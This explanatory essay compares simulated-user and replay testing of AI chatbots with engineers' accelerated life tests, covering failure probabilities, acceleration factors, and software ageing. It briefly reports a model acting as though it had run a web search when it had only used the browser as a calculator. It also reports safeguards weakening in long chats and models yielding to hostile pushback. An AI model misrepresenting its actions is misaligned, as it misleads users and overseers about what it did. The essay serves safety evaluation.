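# Simulated users and accelerated testing as substitutes for months of real-world use of AI

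## Why some failures take months to appear, and what it would mean to find them sooner

A slow-surfacing failure is a fault in an AI system that becomes visible only after weeks or months of real use. Most recent work on such failures concerns chatbots and other products built on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. A chatbot may give a suicide hotline number when a user first mentions wanting to die but, many messages later, produce an answer that its safeguards should have stopped. A model may behave well in a small trial but reveal how to make a dangerous chemical once it is handling billions of requests. Doctors who work for months with software that marks polyps may become worse at finding polyps without it.

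Developers would like to catch these faults before release, but they have little time to do it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) draws on conversations with four successive models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series: GPT-5 from 7 August to 11 November 2025, GPT-5.1 from 12 November to 9 December, GPT-5.2 from 11 December to 31 January 2026, and GPT-5.4 from 12 to 26 March. By 14 May the default model in ChatGPT was GPT-5.5 Instant, according to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). These sampling dates are only a rough guide to how long each model stayed in service, but a fault in GPT-5 that took six months to show would have appeared in February, when two successors were already out.

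Finding a fault late still has some value, because the next model can have it too. OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, and GPT-5.4 still did this. Developers cannot count on faults persisting this way, though, since the rates of several others doubled or halved between neighbouring models.

Three things can delay a failure: the number of conversations it takes before the fault turns up (volume), how long a single conversation or task has to run (length), and how long people and the world around the system take to change (elapsed time). A test that removes one of these delays may leave the others unchanged.

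### Standing in for real users

Researchers usually avoid the wait by simulating the use. A simulated user is a language model that researchers instruct or train to play the human in a conversation. In *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), GPT-5.2 plays a patient who starts with everyday stress and gradually moves towards topics on which a chatbot is more likely to overstep its role. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) bases its simulated users on real people's long-term chat logs, partly because personas that researchers write themselves may misrepresent the people they stand for. The mental-health crisis comes only after a stretch of ordinary history.

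A rollout is one complete generated run of a conversation or task. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a set of tests of how AI affects people, uses a typical procedure. The simulated user writes a message, the model under test replies, and the simulated user writes its next message based on the conversation so far. The run ends at a stop signal or at a limit, here six exchanges, so simulated conversations are not necessarily long.

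Replay tests a new model on conversations that real people have already had. A tester cuts off a recorded conversation after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. For example, if someone asked ChatGPT in January to work out a mortgage payment, a tester in March can give an unreleased model the same request, along with everything that came before it. Williams and colleagues call their version deployment simulation. It generates only one reply, and the user never responds to it.

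### Volume

Suppose a fault occurs in a share *p* of conversations, and that one conversation has no bearing on another. Any single conversation passes without the fault with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a fault occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, 1,000 test conversations have about a 10% chance of revealing it, 10,000 have about a 63% chance, and 30,000 have about a 95% chance. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of seeing a fault takes about 3/*p* conversations, where *p* is the probability that the fault occurs in any one conversation.

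How long that takes in real use depends on how busy the product is. An assistant inside one hospital, with 300 conversations a day, needs a hundred days to reach 30,000. Simulated conversations do not have to wait for one another, so a developer with enough computers can run thousands side by side and finish within a day. This is the delay that simulation handles best. (A product with billions of requests a day passes 30,000 almost at once, and there the months go by because nobody has noticed the fault or connected the complaints.)

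The formula gives the chance that the fault occurs in the test, but someone or something still has to recognise it. If the grader, usually another language model that reads the transcripts, catches only half the cases, the tester needs 60,000 conversations instead of 30,000. Unfamiliar faults are even harder to catch. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, so the rarest kind they could expect to find in a sample of about 700,000 had a rate of roughly 3 in 100,000. They also acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, and under the formula the chance that it would appear is about 10%.

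Nor do all conversations carry the same risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query its own "elicitation probability", the probability that the model's answer to that particular query shows the unwanted behaviour. The chance of at least one failure then becomes

P = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Much of the total risk comes from the few queries most likely to produce a bad answer, so a tester can get by with far fewer than 3/*p* queries. A query that has never produced a bad answer may still have, say, a 0.1% chance of doing so, which the researchers can estimate by sampling many answers or from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. They take the ten riskiest queries in a small test set and convert each probability *p* to the score −log(−log *p*). Plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries, the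 highest scores lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to the number of queries they expect after release. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from only 900, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information came within a factor of ten of the true value. A developer who has seen no failures can still learn a good deal from such a coarse forecast.

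Both formulas hold only if the test conversations resemble the real ones. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test and real queries come from the same distribution, and they treat differences in scale and in distribution as separate reasons why a test can miss a failure. Running more test conversations fixes only the first problem. If no simulated user brings up the subject that triggers the fault, *p* is zero in the test, and the test won't reveal the fault however large *n* is.

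### Length

Some failures appear only late in a long conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that the company's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". A tester would learn very little about how a model behaves at message 300 from a hundred thousand conversations of ten messages each.

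Turns, meaning single messages by either side, have to happen in order because each reply depends on what came before. A tester therefore cannot split one conversation across many machines, as they could a large volume of separate conversations, but they can remove the gaps between messages. Someone who sends ten messages a day and receives ten replies takes fifteen days to reach 300 turns. If a simulated user and the model under test each take twenty seconds per message, they reach 300 turns in 100 minutes. Even with slower models or tool use between messages, this takes only hours. Many such conversations can run at the same time.

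A quicker method is to give the model a long, prefilled conversation history and examine only what it does next. *SimAI* (2026) uses such histories to test how GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 treat vulnerable users. However, a prefilled history may contain replies that the model under test would never have written. If a failure develops through the model's own replies, each a little less strict than the last, the tester has skipped the stage in which it develops.

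A failure can also develop across separate conversations. OpenAI describes cases in which one chat contains faint signs of harmful intent and a later chat contains a request that looks innocent on its own. It addresses this by carrying short factual notes on safety matters from one chat to the next. To test a product that keeps such notes, or any other memory, a developer has to simulate the whole series of conversations. This is more work than simulating a single chat, but it does not take months because the sessions can run back to back.

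### Elapsed time

The time between sessions sometimes matters in itself. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one chat with a user who mentions them once a week for ten weeks. The amount of text is about the same, but the single chat may reflect curiosity, while the weekly mentions may point to something more serious. A tester can date simulated sessions a week apart to see whether the model responds to the gap, but this won't show how ten weeks of talking to a chatbot would have affected a real person.

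Human adaptation is a change in how people think, feel or behave that comes from using a system. People form habits around the system, come to trust it, sometimes too much, and gain or lose skills. Such changes are unusually easy to measure in colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In procedures done *without* the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before they began using it routinely, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. Sánchez treats this drop only as a signal, because a simple before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

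A Norwegian trial, by contrast, found no clear loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Among the less experienced doctors, the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres went from 31.9% to 39.5% and then to 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the last figure was no different from the first. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed throughout. The trial is better designed for the question than the earlier study, but three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the final phase, so it could have missed a modest loss of skill. Whichever study is right,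 more computing power would not have shortened the Norwegian trial, which ran from November 2021 to June 2025, because it measured the skill of 13 people.

A system can also face distribution shift, a change in the mix of conversations or tasks it receives, even if no individual user changes. Tax questions, for instance, become more common before the filing deadline and then drop off. Williams and colleagues list several other causes, including world events, new applications, and new tools that outside companies connect to the chatbot.

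Distribution shift and human adaptation are easy to confuse because they can look the same in the records. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's conversations in January show a user leaning on it heavily for emotional support, and 4% do in June. The cause may be distribution shift, if more lonely people have signed up, or human adaptation, if the January users have grown attached. The transcripts show 4% either way, and a researcher can tell which happened only by following the same people from January to June. OpenAI's replay data could not settle the question, because the company removes account-linked identifiers for privacy before the conversations reach its tests.

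A tester can address distribution shift by using newer conversations or trying to guess what the new mix of conversations will be. Newer conversations don't help with human adaptation until the people in them have had time to change. Each problem can also contribute to the other. For example, people who have come to trust a chatbot may start asking it questions they used to take to a doctor, which changes the mix.

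A failure can also be both rare and slow to develop. Suppose a harmful attachment affects 1 in 10,000 people after three months of use. The formula for volume still applies, but *n* now counts people, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one case takes 30,000 people for three months. A simulation could supply 30,000 personas overnight, but its designers would have to specify how attachment grows in them or leave that to what the simulating model learned from its training text. The resulting rate depends heavily on that choice. Mitchell and colleagues note that most current simulators cover only a few sessions, drift into unrealistic scenarios over longer spans, and cannot surface risks absent from their training data.

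### Three questions for any shortcut

So the questions for each delay are whether a test can shorten it, how much accuracy is lost in doing so, and how anyone would know. Engineers have long asked similar questions about physical products. They use the term "acceleration factor" for normal time to failure divided by time to failure under test, and "reciprocity" for the condition that the number of uses to failure does not depend on how quickly the uses follow one another.

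Simulated users who are more patient and polite than real ones will miss faults that real users run into. If they instead escalate faster than any real user would, they will produce faults that never occur in practice, and the developer may spend weeks on unnecessary repairs.

To find out how accurate a shortcut is, researchers have to compare its forecast with what happened. Williams and colleagues fixed their final predictions for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the real traffic, then checked them against conversations from the second and third weeks after release. Three weeks is long enough to check for a fault that shows in a single reply. But if a change in people takes six months, checking a forecast of it takes at least that long, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then.

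## How engineers compress years of wear into weeks

An accelerated life test runs a product harder or faster than normal so that engineers can learn sooner how long it will last. Manufacturers have relied on such tests for decades because many products last too long to test in any other way. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, give the example of a communications satellite whose schedule leaves only eight months to test components that must then work for 10 or 15 years. If the components are good, hardly any will fail during eight months of ordinary running, so the engineers will learn little except that the parts last longer than that.

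Engineers can speed up wear in several ways. They can use the product more often than a customer would. They can raise the temperature or humidity, which speeds up the chemical reactions that weaken glue or corrode metal. They can apply more voltage or pressure, so that a weakening part fails sooner. For materials that sunlight degrades, some outdoor test sites use mirrors to expose samples to five times normal sunlight. The right method depends on what breaks the product in normal use. If a material fails by drying out, for example, engineers lower the humidity.

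### Predicting a lifetime and looking for weaknesses

Engineers use "accelerated test" for two kinds of test with different purposes. A quantitative test predicts how long a product will last under normal conditions. It might estimate what share of a manufacturer's devices will fail within 10,000 hours at room temperature. Engineers generally have to know beforehand which failure mode, or way of failing, they are interested in. They also need a formula, with some basis in physics or long experience, that relates the harsh conditions of the test to the mild conditions of use.

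A qualitative test looks for weaknesses but doesn't predict how long a product will last. The best known is the highly accelerated life test, or HALT. Engineers expose units to unusually severe combinations of vibration and temperature swings until something breaks. They then study the broken unit to find the root cause and decide whether the same failure could happen to a customer. If it could, they change the design or the manufacturing process.

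That decision can go wrong. Escobar and Meeker retell a case from Wayne Nelson's 1990 textbook in which engineers went to great expense to remove a failure mode that high stress had caused in the test but that would never have occurred in actual use.

Escobar and Meeker consider it very risky at best to predict a product's lifetime from a HALT result, such as by concluding that a device will last ten years on a desk because it survived a week of violent shaking. Engineers use the results to change the product, so the units that broke differ from the ones sold. There is also usually no formula for converting a week of shaking into years on a desk.

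### Using the product more often

Engineers use the acceleration factor (AF), the normal time to failure divided by the time to failure under test, to predict life in normal use from the results of a quantitative test. Escobar and Meeker calculate it for a bearing in a washing machine's agitator. In a household that washes 8 loads a week, the bearing has a median life of 12 years, meaning half of such bearings fail within that time. That is about 5,000 loads, which a laboratory running 16 loads a day, or 112 a week, can complete in roughly 10 months. The acceleration factor is 112/8, or 14.

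The laboratory does not have to wait even 10 months. Some bearings fail well before the median, and engineers can fit a distribution of lifetimes to these early failures and to the running times of the bearings that have survived so far. Escobar and Meeker think a few weeks could be enough to learn something useful. But the engineers then have to extrapolate twice, from fast use to slow use and from early failures to later ones.

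All of this assumes reciprocity, which here means that the bearing lasts for as many loads at 112 a week as at 8. When reciprocity holds, the acceleration factor is the rate of use in the test divided by the normal rate. The assumption is reasonable if each cycle in the test resembles real use and the product has time to return to its resting state between cycles. In one experiment that Escobar and Meeker cite, researchers raised the frequency of the alternating voltage on electrical insulation from 60 to 412 cycles per second. The insulation failed about 6.9 times sooner, matching the ratio of the two frequencies.

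Reciprocity often does not hold. A toaster run continuously in a laboratory never cools, so it builds up more heat than it would in a kitchen, and the number of slices it toasts before failing changes. Some copier parts, by contrast, last for more copies when the machine prints faster. A manufacturer that tested such a part at top speed and assumed reciprocity would overestimate how many copies it would last for customers.

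When engineers suspect a breakdown, they often use a slightly more general formula:

AF = (test rate / normal rate)^*p*

With *p* = 1 this is ordinary reciprocity. If *p* were 0.8 for the washing-machine bearing, the factor would drop from 14 to about 8, and a median life of 10 months in the laboratory would correspond to about 7 years in a home instead of 12. Engineers can estimate *p* by testing at two or more rates. They use the same formula for sunlight, with filters that block part of the light, and check statistically whether *p* differs from 1. According to Escobar and Meeker, reciprocity for light tends to be adequate when test intensities are not too far from those in use.

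A product can also deteriorate while nobody is using it. Suppose the washing machine has a rubber seal that perishes after ten years, however much the household washes. After 10 months at 112 loads a week, the bearing has done 12 years of work but the seal is only 10 months old, so the test would show nothing wrong with the seal. Running the machine faster would make this worse, because the seal would be even younger when the bearing failed.

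Even tests on a plain piece of metal can be sped up only so far. To study metal fatigue, engineers bend or stretch specimens repeatedly until they crack. At 50 cycles a second, a million cycles take about five and a half hours and a hundred million take about 23 days. Faster cycling would shorten the test, but it heats the metal, and hot metal can crack after a different number of cycles. Laboratories generally raise the rate only as far as they can without distorting the result.

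### Raising the temperature

The washing-machine test reproduces normal use and just packs more of it into each week. Heat is a different matter. If a customer will use a part at 50 °C and the laboratory tests it at 120 °C, the engineers need a theory of how temperature changes the speed of whatever destroys the part. The usual one is the Arrhenius relationship, which Svante Arrhenius found by observation in the late 1800s. It gives the rate of a simple chemical reaction as

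rate = γ₀ · exp(−*E*ₐ / *kT*)

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15), *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and γ₀ is a constant that depends on the material. *E*ₐ is the activation energy, roughly the least energy the reaction needs to happen. Engineers usually state it in electronvolts (eV). The higher the activation energy, the more sensitive the reaction is to temperature.

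To get the acceleration factor, engineers divide the rate at the test temperature *T*ₜ by the rate at the temperature of use *T*ᵤ. The constant γ₀ cancels, which leaves

AF = exp[(*E*ₐ / *k*) × (1/*T*ᵤ − 1/*T*ₜ)]

Escobar and Meeker apply this to an electrical power element held together by adhesive. The element is meant for use at 50 °C, and the proposed test would run at 120 °C. At those temperatures the formula reduces to AF ≈ exp(6.39 × *E*ₐ), so the acceleration factor (AF) depends only on the activation energy, *E*ₐ. Experience with the product suggested only that *E*ₐ was between 0.4 and 0.6 eV.

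| Assumed activation energy | Acceleration factor | What 1,000 hours at 120 °C stand for at 50 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 eV | 12.9 | about 1.5 years |
| 0.5 eV | 24.5 | about 2.8 years |
| 0.6 eV | 46.4 | about 5.3 years |

The prediction varies by a factor of more than three across this fairly narrow range of activation energies because the activation energy is in the exponent. Running more units at 120 °C would not reduce that spread, since it would improve only the estimate of the lifetime at 120 °C.

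It helps to test at several temperatures and estimate the activation energy from how much failures speed up as the temperature rises. In one study that Escobar and Meeker describe, a manufacturer wanted to know whether an electronic device would meet its reliability target through 10,000 and 30,000 hours at 10 °C. None of the 30 devices tested at 10 °C failed, but 10 of 100 failed at 40 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C, and 14 of 15 at 80 °C. Because there were no failures at 10 °C, the estimate for that temperature came almost entirely from a line through the results at the three higher temperatures.

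How much to trust such a line depends on what happens inside the device. Real degradation usually involves several chemical steps, each with its own activation energy. The Arrhenius relationship can still work well if one slow step sets the pace for the others, but Escobar and Meeker call this a strong assumption that engineers usually cannot fully verify. For motor insulation, however, the relationship has such a good record that Nelson thinks engineers should suspect the data rather than the formula when the two disagree. That confidence comes from long experience with one kind of material, so it doesn't necessarily apply to a new one.

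For voltage, engineers mostly assume that lifetime falls as some power of the voltage. This formula has no firm basis in physics, but it has often described their data well. In one test of generator insulation, engineers tried 15 samples at each of five voltage levels, from 170 to 220 volts per millimetre, though the insulation was meant for 120. They stopped after 6,480 hours, about nine months. By then 36 of the 75 samples had failed, but none of the 15 at the lowest level had.

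The best estimate of the power was 9, which gives an acceleration factor of about 23 at 170 volts per millimetre. A power of 7 would give 11, and a power of 11 would give 46. So even at the mildest setting in the test, the factor could be half or twice the best estimate. Nothing broke at that setting in nine months, so the engineers could estimate the power only from the harsher settings.

### When the test breaks something else

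Each of these formulas describes only one failure mode, so Escobar and Meeker's first guideline is that an accelerated test must produce the same failure mode that occurs in the field. They illustrate what happens otherwise with a test of light-emitting diodes (LEDs), which dim gradually. The engineers counted an LED as failed once its light had fallen to 60% of the initial level. They tested at six temperatures and two levels of current, but no LED had dimmed that far by the end. So they plotted each LED's decline, extended the line to 60%, and used the time at that point as the failure time.

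The hottest combination, 130 °C with a current of 40 milliamperes, had caused a new failure mode. When the engineers included those results, their estimates of life at 20 °C and 20 milliamperes were physically impossible. They removed the results and fitted the model to the rest.

Engineers tested a plastic insulation for powerful electromagnets at five voltage levels between 100 and 361 kilovolts per millimetre to predict its life at 50. On a logarithmic plot, the lifetimes at the four lower levels lay close to a straight line, but those at the highest level did not. Insulation engineers suggested that heat buildup had affected the results at the highest level but had not mattered at the lower ones, and Meeker and Escobar excluded the highest level from their analysis.

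Both mistakes were easy to spot because one gave an impossible lifetime and the other put one test level off the line formed by the other four. A new failure mode that shifted the prediction by only a factor of two would be much harder to notice, and two or three test settings might be too few to establish a line for comparison.

The problem can arise even if the test produces only failures that also occur in the field, because it may speed up some more than others. For example, when a device repeatedly heats and cools, its parts expand and contract until something cracks. Engineers commonly assume that the number of swings to failure is proportional to 1/(Δ*T*)^β, where Δ*T* is the size of the temperature swing and β depends on the material. Nelson suggests that β is about 2 for some metals and about 5 for the plastics that encase computer chips. With those values, doubling the size of the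 swing makes the metal fail after about a quarter as many swings and the plastic after about 1/32 as many.

Suppose a device's metal joints would crack after 10,000 normal swings and its plastic casing after 40,000. In a test with swings twice as large, the joints last 2,500 swings and the casing lasts 1,250, so the casing fails first instead of the joints. An engineer who sees only cracked casings and multiplies 1,250 by 32 will predict a life of 40,000 normal swings. That is right for the casing, but the device will fail after 10,000, when its joints crack. The company may also spend money on a stronger casing that its customers don't need.

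To fix this, engineers record why each unit failed and analyse each failure mode separately, with its own acceleration factor. A unit that failed because its casing cracked still provides data on the joints, since they lasted at least that long. The engineers then convert the results for each mode back to normal conditions, and the mode that would occur first determines how long the product lasts. In the example, they would have to keep some devices running after the casing cracked, or replace the casings, to see any joints fail. The method only works for failure modes that someone has thought of or that have appeared in the test.

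### How far to trust the curve

Even with a single failure mode, engineers have to choose the shape of the curve they use to extrapolate from the test to normal use. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of metal springs in which this choice mattered a great deal. The engineers compressed springs repeatedly under twelve combinations of conditions and stopped after 5 million compressions. By then, all the springs had broken under some combinations, and none had broken under one. The engineers wanted to know how many compressions it would take for 10% of the springs to break if each compression was only 20 mils (thousandths of an inch).

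The analysis used a family of curves with one adjustable number, λ. With λ = 0, the logarithm of a spring's life depends on the logarithm of the compression distance, the usual assumption in work on metal fatigue, and the estimate was 900 million compressions. With λ = 1, the logarithm of life depends on the distance itself, and the estimate was 84 million.

The data fitted λ = 0 best but did not rule out λ = 1, which is not very surprising because both life estimates lie far beyond the 5 million compressions at which the test ended. The engineers thought λ was near 0 and almost certainly less than 1, based on similar materials that failed in the same way. Escobar and Meeker point out that a cautious designer could assume λ = 1 and plan for the shorter life. More generally, they recommend changing the uncertain assumptions to see how much the answer moves, and showing the results to the people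 who have to make the decision.

In Escobar and Meeker's experience, simple models with the right general shape have been more useful than elaborate ones. In work on related LED data, for example, the analysts at first added a term that let the effect of temperature depend on the current. This improved the fit at the high temperatures and currents used in the test, but when they extended the formula to normal conditions, it gave a shorter life than in the test, even though LEDs should last longer under milder conditions.

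The test results used to fit the curve are a poor check on it. Accelerated tests produce many failures under harsh conditions but few or none close to normal use, where an error in the curve would matter most. Escobar and Meeker warn that the data can usually reveal only the most serious faults in a model.

Escobar and Meeker also quote two short pieces that R. A. Evans wrote for a reliability journal. In 1977 Evans argued that engineers must justify an accelerated test with a physical model or evidence, and that it is not enough to say that results are needed quickly and the test is "the only game in town". In 1991 he called acceleration factors of 10 "not unreasonable", but thought that much larger ones tend to be "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic".

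Evans's limit is one practitioner's judgement, and Escobar and Meeker report no derivation of it. Many of the factors in their own review are larger, including those for the adhesive and the generator insulation. They also calculate a factor of 491 for a fault in the metal layers of an electronic device tested at 160 °C and normally used at 90 °C, assuming an activation energy of 1.2 eV. The factor would be about 290 if the true value were 1.1 eV, and about 820 if it were 1.3 eV. The factor of 491 may be right, but a prediction that depends on it can't be much better than the engineers' knowledge of the activation energy.

 

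The size of the factor matters less when the test resembles normal use. The washing-machine bearing has a factor of 14, also above Evans's limit, but the laboratory washes loads just as a household does. The main risk is that reciprocity fails, which engineers can check by running a second group of machines at a lower rate. The satellite is harder to test. Its engineers need a factor of 15 to 22 to cover 10 to 15 years in eight months, and they can't gain time by removing idle periods if a component already runs day and night in service. They have to use heat, voltage or some other stress, and then a formula to convert the results to normal conditions.

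### Products already on sale

Refrigerators pose the same difficulty, since the compressor already runs for much of the day. In the 1980s General Electric (GE) introduced a new compressor. Magaziner and Patinkin (1989) write in *Cold Competition* that GE's engineers designed it to cost less than a Japanese-made one, but that it required tolerances no manufacturer had achieved in mass production. Owners in a hobbyists' forum thread, *Bad GE fridge compressor design from the 80s question*, remember it failing early. One recalls a compressor that broke within its first year in a house built in 1987. Another recalls GE writing to customers and replacing the compressor in a 1988 refrigerator after a year because so many had failed. These few recollections do not establish how GE had tested the compressor or whether it had passed an accelerated life test, so the case is weak evidence about such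 tests. It does show how a fault can reach customers and take about a year to appear.

Medicines are a better-documented example of handling a prediction that may be wrong. A drug slowly breaks down in its packet, and the manufacturer has to state a shelf life before anyone has stored the final product for that long. The rules come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical standards. According to GMP-Verlag's *ICH* news page, the council adopted a new version of its stability guideline, Q1, in November 2026. It consolidates older guidelines dating from 1996 to 2004 (Federal Register, 2025).

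The acceleration is mild compared with most of the engineering examples. According to Qalitex Laboratories' *Pharmaceutical Stability Guide 2026* (2026), a testing company's press release, companies following the older guidelines typically keep samples at 25 °C and 60% relative humidity for the long-term study, and at 40 °C and 75% for the accelerated one. If a drug had the same activation energy as the adhesive, 0.4 to 0.6 eV, the extra 15 degrees would make it decay only about two to three times as fast. Six months at 40 °C would then equal about 13 to 18 months at 25 °C. Even at 1 eV, the factor would be about 6.5. The higher humidity may speed up decay further, but the factors from temperature alone are within Evans's limit.

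Regulators nevertheless restrict what a company may conclude from accelerated results. According to RAPS's *Convergence*, speakers at a conference on the draft of Q1 explained that shelf life rests on long-term data from the recommended storage conditions, with limited extrapolation from accelerated data where long-term data are lacking. The US Food and Drug Administration published the draft for comment as *Q1 Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2025). To help decide how far a company may go beyond its long-term data, the draft sorts synthetic drugs by whether they changed significantly under the accelerated condition. If a drug meant for storage at room temperature did change, the draft also considers whether it changed at a milder, intermediate condition.

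The draft also has an annex on mathematical models that predict stability, including models built on accelerated studies. Bioprocess Online (2025), a trade publication, describes these models as a supplement to traditional real-time studies.

The real-time studies continue after the medicine goes on sale. Qalitex gives 12 months of long-term data as the standard for a US application to market a new drug, with the studies continuing through the shelf life. According to *Stability Testing of Drug Products*, a guide from the training company FORUM Institut, applicants must commit to this, start studies on commercial-size batches, and tell the authorities immediately if any of these batches is confirmed to be outside its specification. A company that applies with 12 months of data and a proposed shelf life of two years still has a year of storage ahead of it, and its stored samples will usually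 be older than the packets in pharmacies.

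## Which of the engineers' conditions hold for language models

An accelerated life test works only if the product deteriorates with use, the pace of use doesn't matter, the test causes the same failures as ordinary use, and engineers can convert the results to normal conditions. A language model meets some of these conditions more easily than a washing machine does, but barely meets others.

### What builds up with use

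A language model does not wear out with use. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it continues a text, change only when the developer changes them. If a chatbot with the same weights behaves differently after three months, the cause is something other than the weights, such as a longer conversation, notes the product has stored about the user, or changes in the user or in the files and websites the model reads.

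Ordinary software doesn't wear out either, but engineers have still run accelerated life tests on it. Programs that run for a long time often slow down and eventually crash, which researchers call software ageing. Trivedi (2021), in *Accelerated Life Testing (ALT) Applied to Software Systems*, attributes this to errors that build up in a program's working state. A common example is a memory leak, in which the program keeps claiming memory without releasing it.

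Matias, Trivedi and Maciel (2010), in *Using accelerated life tests to estimate time to software aging failure*, tried the engineers' method on a real web server. According to Trivedi's account, it was an old version of Apache that leaked memory when it generated pages on request. Larger pages made the leak worse, so the researchers used page size as the stress. They ran the server seven times at each of three page sizes and counted a run as failed once the server process grew past 100 megabytes. A typical process lasted about 9,300 requests with the smallest pages and about 2,300 with the largest.

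The researchers then fitted the same kind of power formula that engineers use for voltage. Lifetime was roughly inversely proportional to the square of the page size. For the normal size of 200 kilobytes, the formula predicted failure after about 36,500 requests on average, 6% more than the roughly 34,400 it took when they ran the server at that size. The accelerated runs took 105,600 requests in all, about a seventh of what 21 runs at the normal size would have needed.

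It helped that large and small pages set off the same leak, that the acceleration factors were only about 4 to 16, and that the normal lifetime was short enough to check. The test also measured age in requests rather than hours, so its pace did not matter. A process that received one such request every ten seconds would have lasted about four days.

A long conversation similarly fills a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. When the window is full, the product has to drop or summarise the oldest messages, and may lose something important that the user wrote on the first day. A tester can reach that point in a tenth of the turns by making the messages ten times as long, much as Matias and his co-workers used larger pages. This is a reasonable shortcut for failures that depend on the amount of text, but it doesn't speed up testing for failures that depend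 on how many times the user pushes back, because longer messages don't add rounds of argument.

Matias, Barbetta and colleagues (2010), in *Accelerated degradation tests applied to software aging experiments*, report a far larger reduction in testing time for a web server, by a factor of about 685. They used a degradation test, in which engineers measure how far a product has deteriorated instead of waiting for it to fail, as in the LED study. A tester with access to the probabilities behind a language model's words can do something comparable by recording, at every turn, how likely a particular harmful reply is. If that probability climbs from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 over a hundred turns, the tester can see that the risk is rising even though no harmful reply has appeared.

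Researchers can also add wear to a system directly instead of waiting for it to build up. In *Injecting memory leaks to accelerate software failures*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2011) put leaks into a simulated online bookstore and used the rate of memory consumption as the stress. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a prefilled conversation history. Both methods have the same weakness, which is that the damage a tester adds may differ from the damage that would have built up on its own.

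### Whether the pace of use matters

With fixed weights and settings, a model's reply depends on the text it receives and on chance. The time since the previous conversation and the number of others running at once make no difference, so a model has no equivalent of the toaster that never cools. Reciprocity therefore nearly holds on the model's side, and a developer can run a year's worth of separate conversations in a day without distorting the replies.

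The exceptions come from the product around the model. Many products give the model today's date, so if a test runs ninety sessions in an afternoon, they will all have the same date unless the tester changes it. If the tester does change it and the model can search the web, a session dated next March will still get this week's search results.

Stored memory can also depend on elapsed time. Suppose a product condenses each user's recent chats into a short summary every night. Ninety daily sessions produce ninety rounds of summarising, each of which can lose or garble a detail, but ninety sessions run in one afternoon produce only one round. Unless the tester triggers the summary after each simulated day, the test will skip the process most likely to cause a failure that takes time to appear.

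Developers also revise the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) and change the model's tools and filters, sometimes without releasing a new model. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week while one model was in service than between that model and its successor, though they caution that updates to the system prompt complicate this comparison. Either way, a test of the product on release day may be a poor guide to the product two months later, and faster testing doesn't solve that problem.

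None of this applies to the human user. A simulated user that has ninety conversations in an afternoon has only their transcripts, while a real person also sleeps, works and talks to other people between conversations. Only studies of real people can show whether that spacing matters.

### Looking for an equivalent of temperature

To speed up testing by more than removing idle time allows, a tester needs a stress, something that makes failures happen sooner, as heat does for an adhesive. The obvious candidates are conversations longer than most real ones, simulated users more vulnerable or more hostile than most real ones, and tasks with more tool calls.

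Tool calls are the simplest case. If each call has a 0.2% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, a task with 5 calls goes wrong about 1% of the time and a task with 50 about 9.5% of the time. A tester could run the long tasks and use their failure rate to calculate that of the short ones. But if one mistake makes the next more likely, say because the model builds on a file it has already corrupted, the short tasks will fail less often than calculated.

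Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, used survival analysis to study hostile conversations. They asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 700 questions from 39 academic subjects and kept only the conversations that began with a correct answer. A simulated user then made up to eight scripted challenges, such as claiming to be an expert, making an emotional appeal or being rude. A conversation failed at the first wrong answer, and one that got through all eight rounds counted as a survivor, like a bearing still turning when a test ends.

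The researchers compared several statistical models that predict when the failure would happen. In Cox models, a stress multiplies the risk of failure in every round by the same number. In accelerated failure time models, a stress shortens the whole time to failure by a constant factor, as the engineers' acceleration factor does. The accelerated failure time models did better, with an error score of about 0.18 against 0.34 for the Cox models (lower is better). But the gap overstates the support for the engineers' formula, because the Cox models did worse than a forecast that always gave a 50% chance, which would score about 0.25.

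The strongest stress was an abrupt change in what the user was saying from one message to the next. In the fitted model for GPT-4o, such a change cut the expected time to failure to about 15% of what it would otherwise be, an acceleration factor of roughly 7. Gradual change seemed to have the opposite effect. The further a conversation had moved in total, the longer it lasted, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6 depending on the language model. Li and colleagues interpret this as the models adapting.

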